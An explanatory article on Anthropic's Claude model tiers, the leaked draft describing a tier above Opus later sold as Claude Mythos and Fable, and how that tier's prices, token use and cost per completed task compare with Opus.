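# Claude Mythos: Anthropic's model tier above Opus, its cost and the ten-trillion-parameter claim

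## Anthropic's model tiers before Mythos

Claude is a family of large language models from Anthropic, an American AI company. A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting which piece of text should come next, a skill it learns from enormous quantities of existing text. Anthropic sells Claude through subscriptions to its own apps and through an API, an interface that lets other companies' software send requests to Claude, for which Anthropic charges by the amount of text. From March 2024 the family came in three sizes, called Haiku, Sonnet and Opus from smallest to largest. In March 2026 an unpublished company draft became public and revealed a fourth size, larger than Opus, which customers later knew as Claude Mythos and Claude Fable.

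Much of what people then wrote about the new model was about its size and running cost. Many repeated an unsourced figure of ten trillion parameters. Readers need a few concepts and some price history to judge such claims.

### Tiers, versions and names

A tier is a size and price class in a model range that remains as individual models are replaced. Anthropic introduced its tiers with the Claude 3 generation. *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024), Anthropic's technical document for that launch, describes Opus as the most capable model, Haiku as the fastest and cheapest, and Sonnet as the compromise between them. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, explained the commercial reasoning in a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Dario Amodei*). He said some customers wanted a powerful model for difficult analysis or programming and would accept a higher price and a longer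 wait, while others wanted something quick and cheap for jobs like auto-complete. The names come from poetry: a haiku is very short, a sonnet runs to a couple of paragraphs, and a magnum opus is a large work. Amodei described the first Opus as the largest model as well as the smartest, so the tiers followed model size at launch.

In "Claude Opus 4.6", Claude is the family, Opus is the tier and 4.6 is the version number, which marks the generation. A newer model from a lower tier can beat an older one from a higher tier. The *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released within months of Claude 3 Opus, outperformed it while running faster and costing less. Amodei said the aim was for each generation to give more intelligence at the same cost and speed, and Sonnet 3.5 had roughly the cost and speed of Sonnet 3.

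Anthropic's version numbers are irregular. Amodei was still planning a Claude 3.5 Opus at the time of the interview, but Anthropic's price lists go from Opus 3 to Opus 4. In October 2024 the company released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet under the old number, and many users called it 3.6. Amodei conceded that it should have had a better name. He attributed the naming problems partly to some models taking much longer to train than others. He also said the company can improve its training and get a better model with the same "size and shape" as the last one, so a higher version number is not evidence of a bigger model.

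A codename is a working label that a company uses before release, and customers need never see it. A product name is what they order. Developers can request Opus 4.5 more exactly with "claude-opus-4-5-20251101", which identifies one model by its date. The product names of Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models contain the tier's name, so treating the product name and tier name as the same causes little confusion. Mistakes are more likely above Opus, where the leaked draft used the name Capybara for the tier and Anthropic later sold the models under two other names.

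### Tokens, and why input and output have separate prices

Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Anthropic's *Glossary* puts a Claude token at about 3.5 characters of English, so a million tokens is about 3.5 million characters, a little more than an English translation of *War and Peace*. Anthropic quotes its prices per million tokens. A list price of $5/$25 means $5 per million tokens of input and $25 per million tokens of output.

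Input consists of the user's question, any attached documents and any earlier exchanges in the conversation. Claude has all of it from the start and can process the tokens in parallel. It generates output one token at a time, because each new token depends on the prompt and the tokens already written. A reply of 1,000 tokens therefore takes about 1,000 successive passes through the model, which uses the hardware much less efficiently per token than processing input does. According to Anthropic's Claude 3 launch announcement, reprinted by AIwire (2024), Haiku could read a research paper of about 10,000 tokens, including charts, in under three seconds.

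Separate prices for input and output tokens also make each customer's bill better reflect what they use. A lawyer who has Claude read a long contract and answer one question about it uses almost nothing but input, while a programmer who asks for a large piece of new code uses a good deal of output. With a single price per token, the lawyer would pay part of the cost of the programmer's output.

From the first Haiku to Opus 4.6, Anthropic has charged exactly five times as much for output as for input on every model in the three tiers. Its own costs are very unlikely to have kept that ratio for two years, across small and large models and several generations of hardware. The ratio looks like a pricing rule, which is a reason not to treat list prices as measurements of what Anthropic spends.

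The amount of text in a token also varies between models. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, Claude Mythos Preview, the first model of the tier above Opus, and all models from version 4.7 on split text in a new way that produces about 30 percent more tokens from the same passage. If the list price per token is unchanged, the same document costs about 30 percent more to read. Price comparisons between older and newer models need to correct for this difference.

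### Parameters and mixtures of experts

A parameter is one of the numbers that training adjusts. These numbers store everything a model has learned, and their count is the usual measure of its size. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), which grades AI companies on their openness, uses this measure and gives a model with 70 billion parameters as its example.

In a dense model, the simplest design, every token passes through all the parameters. In a mixture of experts, part of the model consists of many parallel blocks, called experts. A small component called a router picks a few experts for each token, and the rest stay idle for that token.

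Suppose a model has 10 billion parameters that every token uses, plus eight experts of 5 billion each, and the router picks two experts per token. (Real models repeat this arrangement layer after layer, with a fresh choice each time, but the arithmetic is the same.)

- Total parameters: 10 + (8 × 5) = 50 billion. This is what the company has to store.
- Active parameters: 10 + (2 × 5) = 20 billion. This is what takes part in the calculation for any one token.

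If the number of experts doubles to sixteen and the router still picks two, the total nearly doubles to 90 billion parameters, while the active count stays at 20 billion. A statement that a model "has ten trillion parameters" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which count is meant and whether the model is a mixture of experts.

Anthropic publishes neither count for Claude. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, which covers the Claude 4 generation, reproduces the company's explanation that information about parameters and architecture is proprietary and withheld to protect its competitive position. Anthropic argued that it should still get the point for basic model properties because it discloses most of the others, but CRFM gave it zero. The company also declined to disclose the training compute, the amount of training data, the number and type of chips, or the cost of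 building the model. These omissions matter nearly as much as the missing parameter count, because an outsider who knew the training compute and the amount of data could make a fair guess at the model's size.

Anthropic's own documents do not settle whether any Claude model is a mixture of experts or how many parameters it has. On size, Anthropic has disclosed only that within the Claude 3 generation, Opus was larger than Sonnet and Sonnet larger than Haiku. This ordering does not apply across generations, and nothing public rules out that a recent Opus is smaller than the Opus of 2024. Outsiders have published estimates of Opus's size, but these are inferences.

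### The range in March 2026

When the draft became public, Anthropic's newest released model was Sonnet 4.6, which came out on 17 February. In *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.6*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that it performed about as well as Opus 4.5, a model from the tier above that was only three months older. Sonnet 4.6 kept the usual Sonnet price.

The last column of the table shows what the same hour-long coding session would cost on each model. The session, a worked example from Anthropic's *Pricing*, uses 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens. The costs exclude the small separate fee for running time.

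| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Example session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | $1 | $5 | $0.125 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | $3 | $15 | $0.375 |
| Opus 4.6 | $5 | $25 | $0.625 |

*Claude Model Pricing* (2026), Anthropic's rate card of 31 August, still listed the same prices for these three models. Anthropic has tended to keep a model's price the same after launch and to change prices when it releases a new model.

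Many customers pay less than the list price. Anthropic charges half price for batch processing, which is for work that can wait. For these models, it also charges only a tenth of the input price for any part of a request that repeats recently stored text. A few customers paid more in February 2026, when Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 normally accepted up to 200,000 tokens of input and Anthropic charged a higher rate for a test version that accepted a million. Multiplying Anthropic's traffic by its list prices will probably overestimate its revenue.

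### The Opus price cut of November 2025

The prices in the table were fairly recent. The Claude 3 models launched in March 2024 at $15/$75 for Opus, $3/$15 for Sonnet and $0.25/$1.25 for Haiku, according to Willison's *The new Claude 3 model family from Anthropic*. Opus stayed at $15/$75 through versions 4 and 4.1, and Anthropic's product page *Claude Opus 4.1* lists that price. Anthropic cut the price by two-thirds, to $5/$25, with Opus 4.5 in November 2025, as The Decoder reported in *Claude Opus 4.5 arrives with Anthropic cutting prices by two-thirds*. The coding session in the table would have cost $1.875 on Opus 4.1.

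In *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, Anthropic said the lower price would make Opus-level capability available to more users. Opus 4.1 had also cost five times as much per token as Sonnet 4.5 while scoring lower on a prominent index, so many customers had no reason to buy it. *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens*, an article on the site of the education company DeepLearning.AI, cites scores from the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, a weighted average of ten benchmarks. Opus 4.1 scored 59 and Sonnet 4.5 scored 63. Opus 4.5 scored 70, which put Opus back above Sonnet.

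Anthropic did not say whether Opus 4.5 was smaller than its predecessor. A company can cut a price by two-thirds because the new model has fewer active parameters, because its chips and software have improved, or because it has accepted a lower profit margin. One detail in the announcement suggests that the cost of serving Opus fell. Anthropic raised the limits for subscribers on its Max and Team Premium plans, so that they got roughly as many Opus tokens as they had previously had Sonnet tokens. These subscribers pay a flat fee, so Anthropic bears the cost of extra usage within the limits. Raising the limits would have been odd if Opus 4.5 had been as expensive to run as its predecessor. But the higher limits don't show whether any savings came from a smaller model or from better chips and software.

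The cost of a task also depends on how many tokens the model uses. Opus 4.5 has an effort setting that controls how much it writes while working on a problem. By Anthropic's figures, at medium effort it matched Sonnet 4.5's best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, with 76 percent fewer output tokens. For work that took Sonnet 4.5 a million output tokens, at a cost of $15, Opus 4.5 would use 240,000, at a cost of $6, despite its higher list price per token. Opus 4.5 was still more expensive to run than competing models on Artificial Analysis's index. The firm spent $1,498 testing it, against $1,201 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and $859 for OpenAI's GPT-5.1, even though Opus generated only a little over half as many tokens as either.

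Over the same two years, Sonnet stayed at $3/$15 from Claude 3 to Sonnet 4.6, while Haiku's price rose fourfold. An older Anthropic price list has Haiku 3 at $0.25/$1.25, Haiku 3.5 at $0.80/$4 and Haiku 4.5 at $1/$5. An Opus token cost sixty times as much as a Haiku token in March 2024, but only five times as much two years later. The models' relative sizes are very unlikely to have changed by anything close to that twelvefold difference, which is a reason for caution about inferring parameter counts from prices. The Opus price has since changed again, to $4/$20 in Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5*, and the new, more expensive tier now sits above it.

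## What the leaked draft said about a tier above Opus

On 26 March 2026 the business magazine Fortune reported that Anthropic had exposed details of an unreleased model. Nearly 3,000 internal files, including a draft blog post announcing the model, were in a publicly searchable data store. WaveSpeed's *Claude Mythos API & Pricing* (2026), a vendor's guide for developers that draws on Fortune's reporting, credits the discovery to Roy Paz of the company LayerX Security and Alexandre Pauwels of the University of Cambridge. A misconfigured content management system, the software a company uses to write and publish its web pages, caused the exposure. Anthropic blamed human error and described the files as early drafts.

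WaveSpeed quotes the draft secondhand and mixes its own guesses with the quotations. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic debuts Project Glasswing* (2026) repeats one key phrase, but it also takes the phrase from Fortune, so their agreement is weak evidence of the draft's wording.

### What Anthropic confirmed

In March, Anthropic acknowledged that it was testing the model. It called the model a "step change" in capabilities and the most capable it had built, and said the model posed serious cybersecurity risks. The phrase "step change" dates from that March statement, although *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026), a Fortune article from June, links it to the official announcement in April. According to WaveSpeed, Anthropic had finished training the model and was testing it with a small group of customers it had selected. Anthropic's staff had been using an early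 version since 24 February, according to its *System Card* (2026), the model's technical and safety document.

Anthropic acknowledged that the files were genuine when it called them early drafts, but it did not endorse everything in them. A draft can contain a name the company later drops or a cost estimate that soon goes out of date. Neither WaveSpeed nor Nolan reports that in March Anthropic confirmed the name Capybara or the size comparison with Opus.

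### Capybara and Mythos

In the draft, Anthropic introduced Capybara as "a new name for a new tier of model", so the name referred to a tier, as Opus and Sonnet do.

How Capybara relates to the name Mythos is less clear. WaveSpeed calls Claude Mythos the model's internal codename and Capybara a tier "tied to" it, but elsewhere writes "Mythos / Capybara" as if they were the same. The simplest reading is that Mythos was a model in the Capybara tier, though that would have been unusual, since Anthropic's other models carry the name of their tier. Anthropic may instead have still been choosing between the two names. The quoted passages fit both readings.

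Mythos turned out to be the public name. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of 7 April, introduced the model as Claude Mythos Preview and traced the name to the Ancient Greek for "utterance" or "narrative". In a footnote to its June launch post, Anthropic called the whole tier "Mythos-class" and derived Fable from the Latin *fabula*, "that which is told". Both names fit the literary series of Haiku, Sonnet and Opus better than Capybara does. Neither announcement uses the name Capybara, and Anthropic has sold no model under it.

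### "Larger and more intelligent"

The draft described the tier as "larger and more intelligent than our Opus models", which is the draft's only reported statement about size. A model with 10 percent more parameters than Opus would fit that description, as would one with ten times as many. Anthropic has never published a parameter count for Opus, so the comparison doesn't give a numerical minimum either.

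The draft also does not specify whether "larger" refers to total or active parameters. In a mixture-of-experts model, the total can grow while the active count stays the same.

Read literally, the plural "Opus models" puts the new tier above every earlier Opus, including the first one from 2024, which could be bigger than its successors. But the sentence comes from a draft announcement, and its writer may have had only the current Opus in mind.

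Anthropic's later statements about the tier are mostly about capability. The June footnote places Mythos-class models above Opus "in capability" and does not mention size. *Claude models explained*, Anthropic's undated guide for customers, does mention size. It contrasts Opus with "larger models such as Fable", which it says have more wisdom, creativity and writing skill even where benchmark scores are similar. The guide is better evidence than the draft because Anthropic chose to publish it.

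However, the guide describes Fable, which came out after the model in the draft. In June, Anthropic told Mythos Preview users that its successor, Mythos 5, would be comparable or somewhat stronger in most cases and cost them substantially less. Mythos 5 could be a different size from Mythos Preview. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's site about the June release, lists the parameter count and architecture as undisclosed.

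The claim of greater intelligence is easier to check. SiliconANGLE reports that Mythos Preview solved 93.9 percent of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 80.8 percent for Opus 4.6. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder programming test, Mythos Preview scored 77.8 percent and Opus 4.6 scored 53.4 percent.

A big gain in capability does not imply an equally big gain in size. For the system card, Anthropic combined many benchmarks into one index and found that its models had improved 1.86 to 4.3 times faster in the period leading up to Mythos Preview than before, depending on where the analysts split the timeline. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research rather than AI assistance, and kept the details private. Some of that research may have been about training bigger models, or it may have improved models without making them bigger.

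### "Very expensive"

The draft also warned that the model was "very expensive for us to serve" and would be "very expensive for our customers to use". Anthropic could measure the serving cost, and it would set the customer price itself. The claim about serving cost is probably true, because a company has little reason to invent high running costs in a launch announcement, although the claim also prepares customers for a high price.

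The phrase "very expensive" is not enough to infer a parameter count, because the expense could have several causes. The most obvious is that the model used more parameters for each token than Opus did. It could also have written more tokens per task, or engineers might not yet have adapted the serving software to it.

It is also unclear whether customers should have expected a high price per token or a high cost per finished task. Opus 4.5, for example, cost more per token than Sonnet 4.5 but could cost less per task.

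Anthropic first priced the tier at $25/$125, five times the price of Opus 4.6, which confirmed the draft's warning. The current product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, lists $8/$40. The warning applied to one model at one time, so it isn't a permanent fact about the tier.

### More efficiency before general release

WaveSpeed reports that Anthropic said it was working to make the model "much more efficient" before any general release. WaveSpeed does not specify whether the quote comes from the draft or from a spokesperson, so its origin is less certain than that of the statements on size and expense. If the report is right, Anthropic expected the model's running costs to fall from their March level.

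WaveSpeed then guesses how the company might do it, and its three suggestions would have different effects on size:

- **Distillation** trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The model that customers receive has fewer parameters.
- **Quantization** stores each parameter with less precision. The model takes up less memory, but the number of parameters stays the same.
- **Better inference**, meaning more efficient ways of running the finished model, can cut costs without changing the model at all.

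None of these methods appears in the wording attributed to Anthropic. But the first possibility alone makes it risky to apply a size estimate for the March model to Fable 5.

WaveSpeed also concludes that the release date depended on engineering progress, but elsewhere in the same article it attributes the timing to safety evaluation results. Anthropic's later explanations support the safety account. In the system card, the company wrote that it was withholding the model from general release "largely" because of its cybersecurity skills, which attackers could use as well as defenders. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Nolan in June that the company was releasing Fable 5 because it had more confidence in its safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports that Amodei still gave safety as the reason in October, when he said Anthropic had held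 Mythos back for four months.

Safety was probably the main reason, but cost may have contributed. The word "largely" allows for other reasons, and a company would rather be known for caution than for a shortage of computing power. The price per token also fell by 60 percent between Mythos Preview and Fable 5, so by the time Anthropic opened the tier to everyone, it had either made the models cheaper to run or accepted a lower margin.

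### Early access first

According to WaveSpeed, Anthropic planned to offer the model first to organisations that defend against cyberattacks. These organisations would get "a head start" in strengthening their code before attackers began using AI to exploit its flaws. The plan did not specify who would take part, how long early access would last or whether ordinary customers would eventually get the same model.

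Twelve days after the leak, Anthropic carried out the first part of this plan through Project Glasswing, which gave a group of large technology companies and more than 40 other organisations access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic said it did not plan to make the model generally available, but hoped to offer other models of the same class widely once it had suitable safeguards. The general release people were discussing in March came with a later model, Fable 5.

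### What was missing

WaveSpeed found no dollar price in the accounts of the leak and warned that anyone publishing a price per token was making it up. Its guide identifies several other gaps as of early April:

- Anthropic had given no release date and no timetable for the phased rollout through its API.
- Its public documentation had no entry for Mythos or Capybara, so developers had no model name to request.
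- The draft mentioned a change in how Anthropic would distribute its models, but the reports gave no specifics. It was unclear, for example, whether Claude Code, the company's programming tool, would include the new model.

WaveSpeed inferred that the new tier would almost certainly cost more than Opus 4.6, because each existing tier cost more than the one below it. This was sensible, but existing prices were a poor guide to how much more. Sonnet cost three times as much as Haiku, and Opus cost five-thirds as much as Sonnet. Applying those ratios to Opus's input price of $5 gives $15 and about $8.30. Before the price cut of November 2025, Opus had cost five times as much as Sonnet, and that ratio gives $25. Anthropic announced the last of these prices in April, but nobody in March had a good reason to prefer it to the other two.

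Neither WaveSpeed nor SiliconANGLE reports a parameter count from the draft, whether ten trillion or any other number.

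## How the tier was released and what customers pay

Between April and November 2026, the price of the new tier fell by 68 percent, from $25/$125 for Claude Mythos Preview to $8/$40 for the 5.2 models. Over the same months, Anthropic opened the tier to the public and twice released an Opus model that matched or beat the more expensive model.

### From selected partners to general sale

Anthropic's web page for the programme, *Claude Project Glasswing*, lists twelve launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Anthropic itself. These partners and the 40 or so other organisations could use Mythos Preview through Anthropic's API or the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to cover their work during the preview. Split evenly among about fifty organisations, the full amount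 would come to $2 million each, enough for 16 billion output tokens at the list price.

The $25/$125 list price is weak evidence of what anyone was willing to pay, because only programme members could buy the model and they could use credits from Anthropic. The credits also cost Anthropic less than their face value if the list price was above its serving cost. Anthropic later extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in more than fifteen countries.

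In the launch post *Claude Opus 4.8*, Anthropic said it expected to offer Mythos-class models to all its customers within weeks. On 9 June it launched Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for vetted users, both at $10/$50. Fable has been on general sale since its launch, apart from a suspension that began in June under US export controls.

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 followed on 1 September at the same base price. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), however, Anthropic cut the charge by 75 percent for text that Claude has already processed. The 5.2 models came out on 9 November with a base price 20 percent lower, according to Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

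The table compares each price with that of the newest Opus model at the time.

| From | New tier | Price | Newest Opus | Opus price | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | $25/$125 | Opus 4.6 | $5/$25 | 5 |
| 9 June | Fable 5, Mythos 5 | $10/$50 | Opus 4.8 | $5/$25 | 2 |
| 24 July | Fable 5, Mythos 5 | $10/$50 | Opus 5 | $5/$25 | 2 |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 | $10/$50 | Opus 5 | $5/$25 | 2 |
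| 22 September | Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 | $10/$50 | Opus 5.5 | $4/$20 | 2.5 |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 | $8/$40 | Opus 5.5 | $4/$20 | 2 |

Output costs exactly five times as much as input in every row, as in the older tiers. Anthropic also seems to keep the price of Fable at twice that of Opus. The ratio rose to 2.5 when Anthropic cut the Opus price by 20 percent in September, and returned to 2 seven weeks later when it cut the Fable price by the same percentage.

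Competition could also explain the November cut. The new price put Fable 20 percent below OpenAI's flagship GPT-6 Astra, which cost $10/$50. *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models* (Forlini, 2026) places the release in the context of a price war among AI companies and Anthropic's approaching stock market listing. The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance* attributes the July pricing of Opus 5 to pressure from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and from Chinese companies. If Anthropic was responding to competitors or keeping a fixed ratio, the November cut is not evidence that Fable 5.2 is a smaller model than Fable 5.1.

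### One model under two names

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model but differ in the software around it. Anthropic runs separate AI systems, called classifiers, that check requests to Fable for possible misuse in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy Claude's abilities by training a competing model on its answers. At launch, when a classifier flagged a request, the older Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user got a notice. Anthropic calls this a fallback. Organisations that Anthropic has vetted can use Mythos 5, which runs without some of these restrictions.

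The names therefore show what a customer is allowed to do, not how large the model is. They also don't cover every version, since in June Anthropic planned a programme for biologists that would switch off Fable's biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones.

Anthropic charges the same for both names, so a customer can't get Mythos by paying more. With both, Anthropic also stores all traffic for 30 days for safety monitoring, as it does for all Mythos-class models but not for Opus 5. Some businesses with confidential data may mind this more than the price.

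Anthropic said at launch that fewer than 5 percent of sessions involved fallback, and that Fable 5 performed essentially as well as Mythos 5 in the rest. Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded fallback in about 8 percent of the tasks in its Intelligence Index. The two figures are compatible because the index contains more scientific questions than most customers' work does.

Fallback makes Fable's test scores harder to interpret, because they include some answers from Opus. The effect is usually small. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research work, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 percent and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 percent. But on offensive cybersecurity tests, Fable 5 made no progress when Anthropic blocked flagged requests instead of passing them to Opus.

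### Cached text, batches and speed

A programming agent works through a long job in many steps and sends much of the same text back to the model at each one. Anthropic charges a discounted price for this repeated text, which it calls a cache read. For Fable 5, the price was $1.00 per million tokens, the usual tenth of the input price. Anthropic cut it to $0.25 with Fable 5.1, a fortieth of the input price. It now charges $0.20 for both Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, so cached text costs the same in both tiers.

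How much this saves depends on the job. CloudZero (2026), a company that sells software for tracking cloud and AI spending, works through an agent run with these ingredients:

- 50,000 tokens of instructions and tools, which the agent stores once and rereads in each of 40 turns
- 400,000 tokens of new input
- 300,000 tokens of output

The run costs $20.13 on Fable 5.1 and $16.10 on Fable 5.2. At Fable 5's prices it would have cost $21.63, so September's cut in cache prices saved only 7 percent. On Opus 5.5 it costs $8.25, because output makes up most of the bill and Opus output costs half as much.

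Artificial Analysis (2026) found a much larger saving in its own tests. It reported in September that the average task on Fable 5.1 would have cost about $5.16 without the cut, which reduced that by about $1.40, or 27 percent. At a saving of $0.75 per million tokens, the model must have reread nearly 1.9 million tokens from the cache in the average task.

Customers can also pay less for slower processing or more for faster processing. Batch processing halves the price of Fable 5.2 to $4/$20, the same as Opus 5.5 at normal speed. Fast mode generates tokens up to 2.5 times faster at double the price, which is $16/$80 for Fable 5.2 and $8/$40 for Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 in fast mode therefore costs the same as Fable 5.2 at normal speed.

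### What one request costs

Suppose a programmer sends Claude 60,000 tokens of code and instructions and receives 12,000 tokens back. Without caching or other discounts, the bill is as follows.

| Model | Input | Output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | $0.30 | $0.30 | $0.60 |
| Mythos Preview | $1.50 | $1.50 | $3.00 |
| Fable 5 or 5.1 | $0.60 | $0.60 | $1.20 |
| Fable 5.2 | $0.48 | $0.48 | $0.96 |
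| Opus 5.5 | $0.24 | $0.24 | $0.48 |

Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 cost the same as the Fable models with the same numbers.

The table uses the same number of tokens for every model, so it slightly understates the cost of the newer models relative to Opus 4.6, because they split the same text into about 30 percent more tokens. On Mythos Preview, the programmer's request would come to about 78,000 input tokens and 15,600 output tokens, and would cost $3.90. Mythos Preview therefore cost about 6.5 times as much as Opus 4.6 for the same text, although its price per token was five times as high. Comparisons between Fable and Opus 4.8 or later don't need this correction.

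### The cost of a completed task

Failed attempts add to the cost of completing a task. Suppose each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, and the user keeps trying until one succeeds. The user pays for the first attempt and, with probability 1 − *p*, must start again, so the expected total cost is *E* = *c* + (1 − *p*)*E*, which simplifies to *E* = *c*/*p*. If Opus 4.6 succeeds half the time at $0.60 an attempt, a completed task costs $1.20 on average.

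To break even, the more expensive model's success rate must be higher than the cheaper model's by the same factor as its cost. If both use the same number of tokens, Mythos Preview had to succeed five times as often as Opus 4.6. Since a success rate can't exceed 100 percent, Mythos Preview could not be cheaper on jobs where Opus succeeded more than 20 percent of the time. At a price ratio of 2, Fable can be cheaper on jobs where Opus succeeds up to 50 percent of the time. During the seven weeks when the ratio was 2.5, the limit was 40 percent.

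If Opus succeeds at a hard job 30 percent of the time and the larger model 90 percent, a completed task would have cost $2.00 on Opus 4.6 and $3.33 on Mythos Preview in April. At the same success rates in June, it would have cost $2.00 on Opus 4.8 and $1.33 on Fable 5. The June price cut alone made the larger model cheaper for this job.

Real differences in success rates are often smaller than in the example. On SWE-bench Pro, Mythos Preview solved less than 1.5 times as many problems as Opus 4.6. At the example's prices, each solved problem would cost $3.86 with Mythos Preview and $1.12 with Opus 4.6.

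This calculation, which strongly favors Opus, assumes that retries are independent and equally likely to succeed. But a benchmark score is an average over problems of very different difficulty. Suppose a model succeeds 90 percent of the time on half of a company's tasks and 10 percent of the time on the other half. Its average success rate is 50 percent, so the formula predicts two attempts per completed task. The easy tasks actually need 1.1 attempts on average and the hard ones need 10, or about 5.6 overall. At $0.48 an attempt, the company pays $2.67 per task instead of the predicted $0.96.

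When success rates vary from task to task, dividing by the average success rate always understates the cost of finishing every task. If the model has no chance on some tasks, the retries never end. The mistake usually favours the cheaper model, because it tends to have more tasks it can't do. The $1.12 figure for Opus 4.6 depends on the model eventually solving the SWE-bench Pro problems it failed, but it would probably fail some of them every time.

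Retries on a single task can also depend on one another. A model that misread the instructions once is likely to misread them again. If it continues from its own broken code, its second attempt may be less likely to succeed than its first, although a helpful error message can improve its chances.

A safer plan is to try the cheaper model once and send the tasks it fails to the more expensive one. With Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, the user pays $0.48 for every task and another $0.96 for each one that Opus fails. This costs less than sending every task to Fable if Opus solves more than half of them. The user must be able to tell when Opus has failed, but the calculation doesn't depend on retries being independent.

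Checking whether an attempt succeeded can cost more than running the model. If an engineer's time to check each attempt is worth $5, an attempt costs $5.48 with Opus 5.5 and $5.96 with Fable 5.2. Fable then needs a success rate only 9 percent higher to break even, for example 60 percent compared with 55 percent for Opus. For work that people have to review, a small advantage in reliability can justify twice the price per token. A lower price would not help with work that Fable's classifiers block, because its chance of success is zero unless another model takes over.

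### How many tokens the models use

These examples give both models the same number of tokens, but in practice they rarely use the same number. Like Opus 4.5, Anthropic's recent models have an effort setting, now with five levels: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. Fortune's *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5* (2026) links the setting's prominence at that launch to customers' worries about their AI bills.

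Artificial Analysis measures the cost per task of running each model on its index. Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026) gives the July figures, and CloudZero reproduces the November ones.

| Measured in | Model and effort | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Opus 4.8, max | 56 | $1.80 |
| July | Opus 5, max | 61 | $2.03 |
| July | Fable 5, max | 60 | $2.75 |
| September | Opus 5, max | 63 | $2.34 |
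| September | Fable 5, max | 62 | $3.14 |
| September | Fable 5.1, xhigh | 65 | $2.72 |
| September | Fable 5.1, max | 66 | $3.76 |
| November | Opus 5.5, max | 59 | $10.04 |
| November | Fable 5.2, low | 54 | $3.10 |
| November | Fable 5.2, high | 62 | $9.08 |
| November | Fable 5.2, xhigh | 62 | $14.83 |
| November | Fable 5.2, max | 65 | $26.54 |

Only rows from the same month are comparable, because the firm changes the tests in its index. Fable 5.1 at max effort cost $3.76 per task in September and $12.99 on the November version.

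In July, Fable 5 cost twice as much as Opus 5 for every kind of token but only about 1.35 times as much per task, for about the same score. Opus 5 must therefore have used roughly 50% more tokens, weighting each kind by its price. Opus 5 was also cheaper per task on AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis' test of professional office work. The firm's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a cost per task of $17.79 for Opus 5 and $22.30 for Fable 5, with Opus 5 clearly ahead on quality.

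Anthropic's own comparisons were more favourable to Opus. According to *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, Opus 5 came within half a percent of Fable 5's best score on the programming test CursorBench at half the cost per task. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs, Opus 5 beat Fable 5's best result at just over a third of the cost. Artificial Analysis's figure of a 26 percent saving over a broad set of tasks is a better guide, because Anthropic had a reason to pick the tests where its new model looked cheapest.

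By November, whether Fable 5.2 cost more than Opus 5.5 depended on the effort setting. At high effort, the default for API customers, Fable scored three points more than Opus did at max effort and cost about a dollar less per task. At max effort, Fable cost 2.6 times as much as Opus. The xhigh setting cost 63 percent more than high for the same score.

The effort setting also affected cost more than the November price cut did. At max effort, Fable 5.2 cost about twice as much per task as Fable 5.1, although every list price was 20 percent lower, so it must have used around 2.5 times as many tokens, again weighting each kind by its price.

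A model with higher list prices can cost less per task, as results from FrontierCode 2.0 show. This benchmark tests whether a model's changes are good enough to merge into real software projects. Fable 5.2 at high effort averaged $6.72 per task, while Opus 5.5 at max effort averaged $12.82 for a nearly identical score, according to figures Franzen took from Anthropic's technical document for the 5.2 models. Both succeeded about 45 percent of the time, so each acceptable change cost about $15 on Fable and $28 on Opus. Fable's list prices are twice those of Opus for everything except cached text, so Opus probably used between two and four times as many tokens. At max effort, Fable averaged $44.70 per task and scored lower than at xhigh.

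Anthropic estimates that Opus 5.5 costs 40 percent less to run on typical work than Opus 5, the model it replaced. Every price fell by at least 20 percent, so this implies that it uses at most a quarter fewer tokens. Customers quoted on the product page *Claude Opus 4.8*, which Anthropic has since updated for Opus 5.5, report bigger reductions. The storage company Box found that Opus 5.5 used a third of the tokens that Opus 5 did, and a trading firm cut the cost of its programming tasks by 40 to 50 percent. Anthropic chose these testimonials, so its 40 percent estimate is more sensible to plan with.

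### Opus catches up, twice

Fable 5 belongs to a tier that costs twice as much as Opus, and at first it performed better than Opus. In June it led the Artificial Analysis index. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, it scored 53 percent, more than seven points above Opus 4.8.

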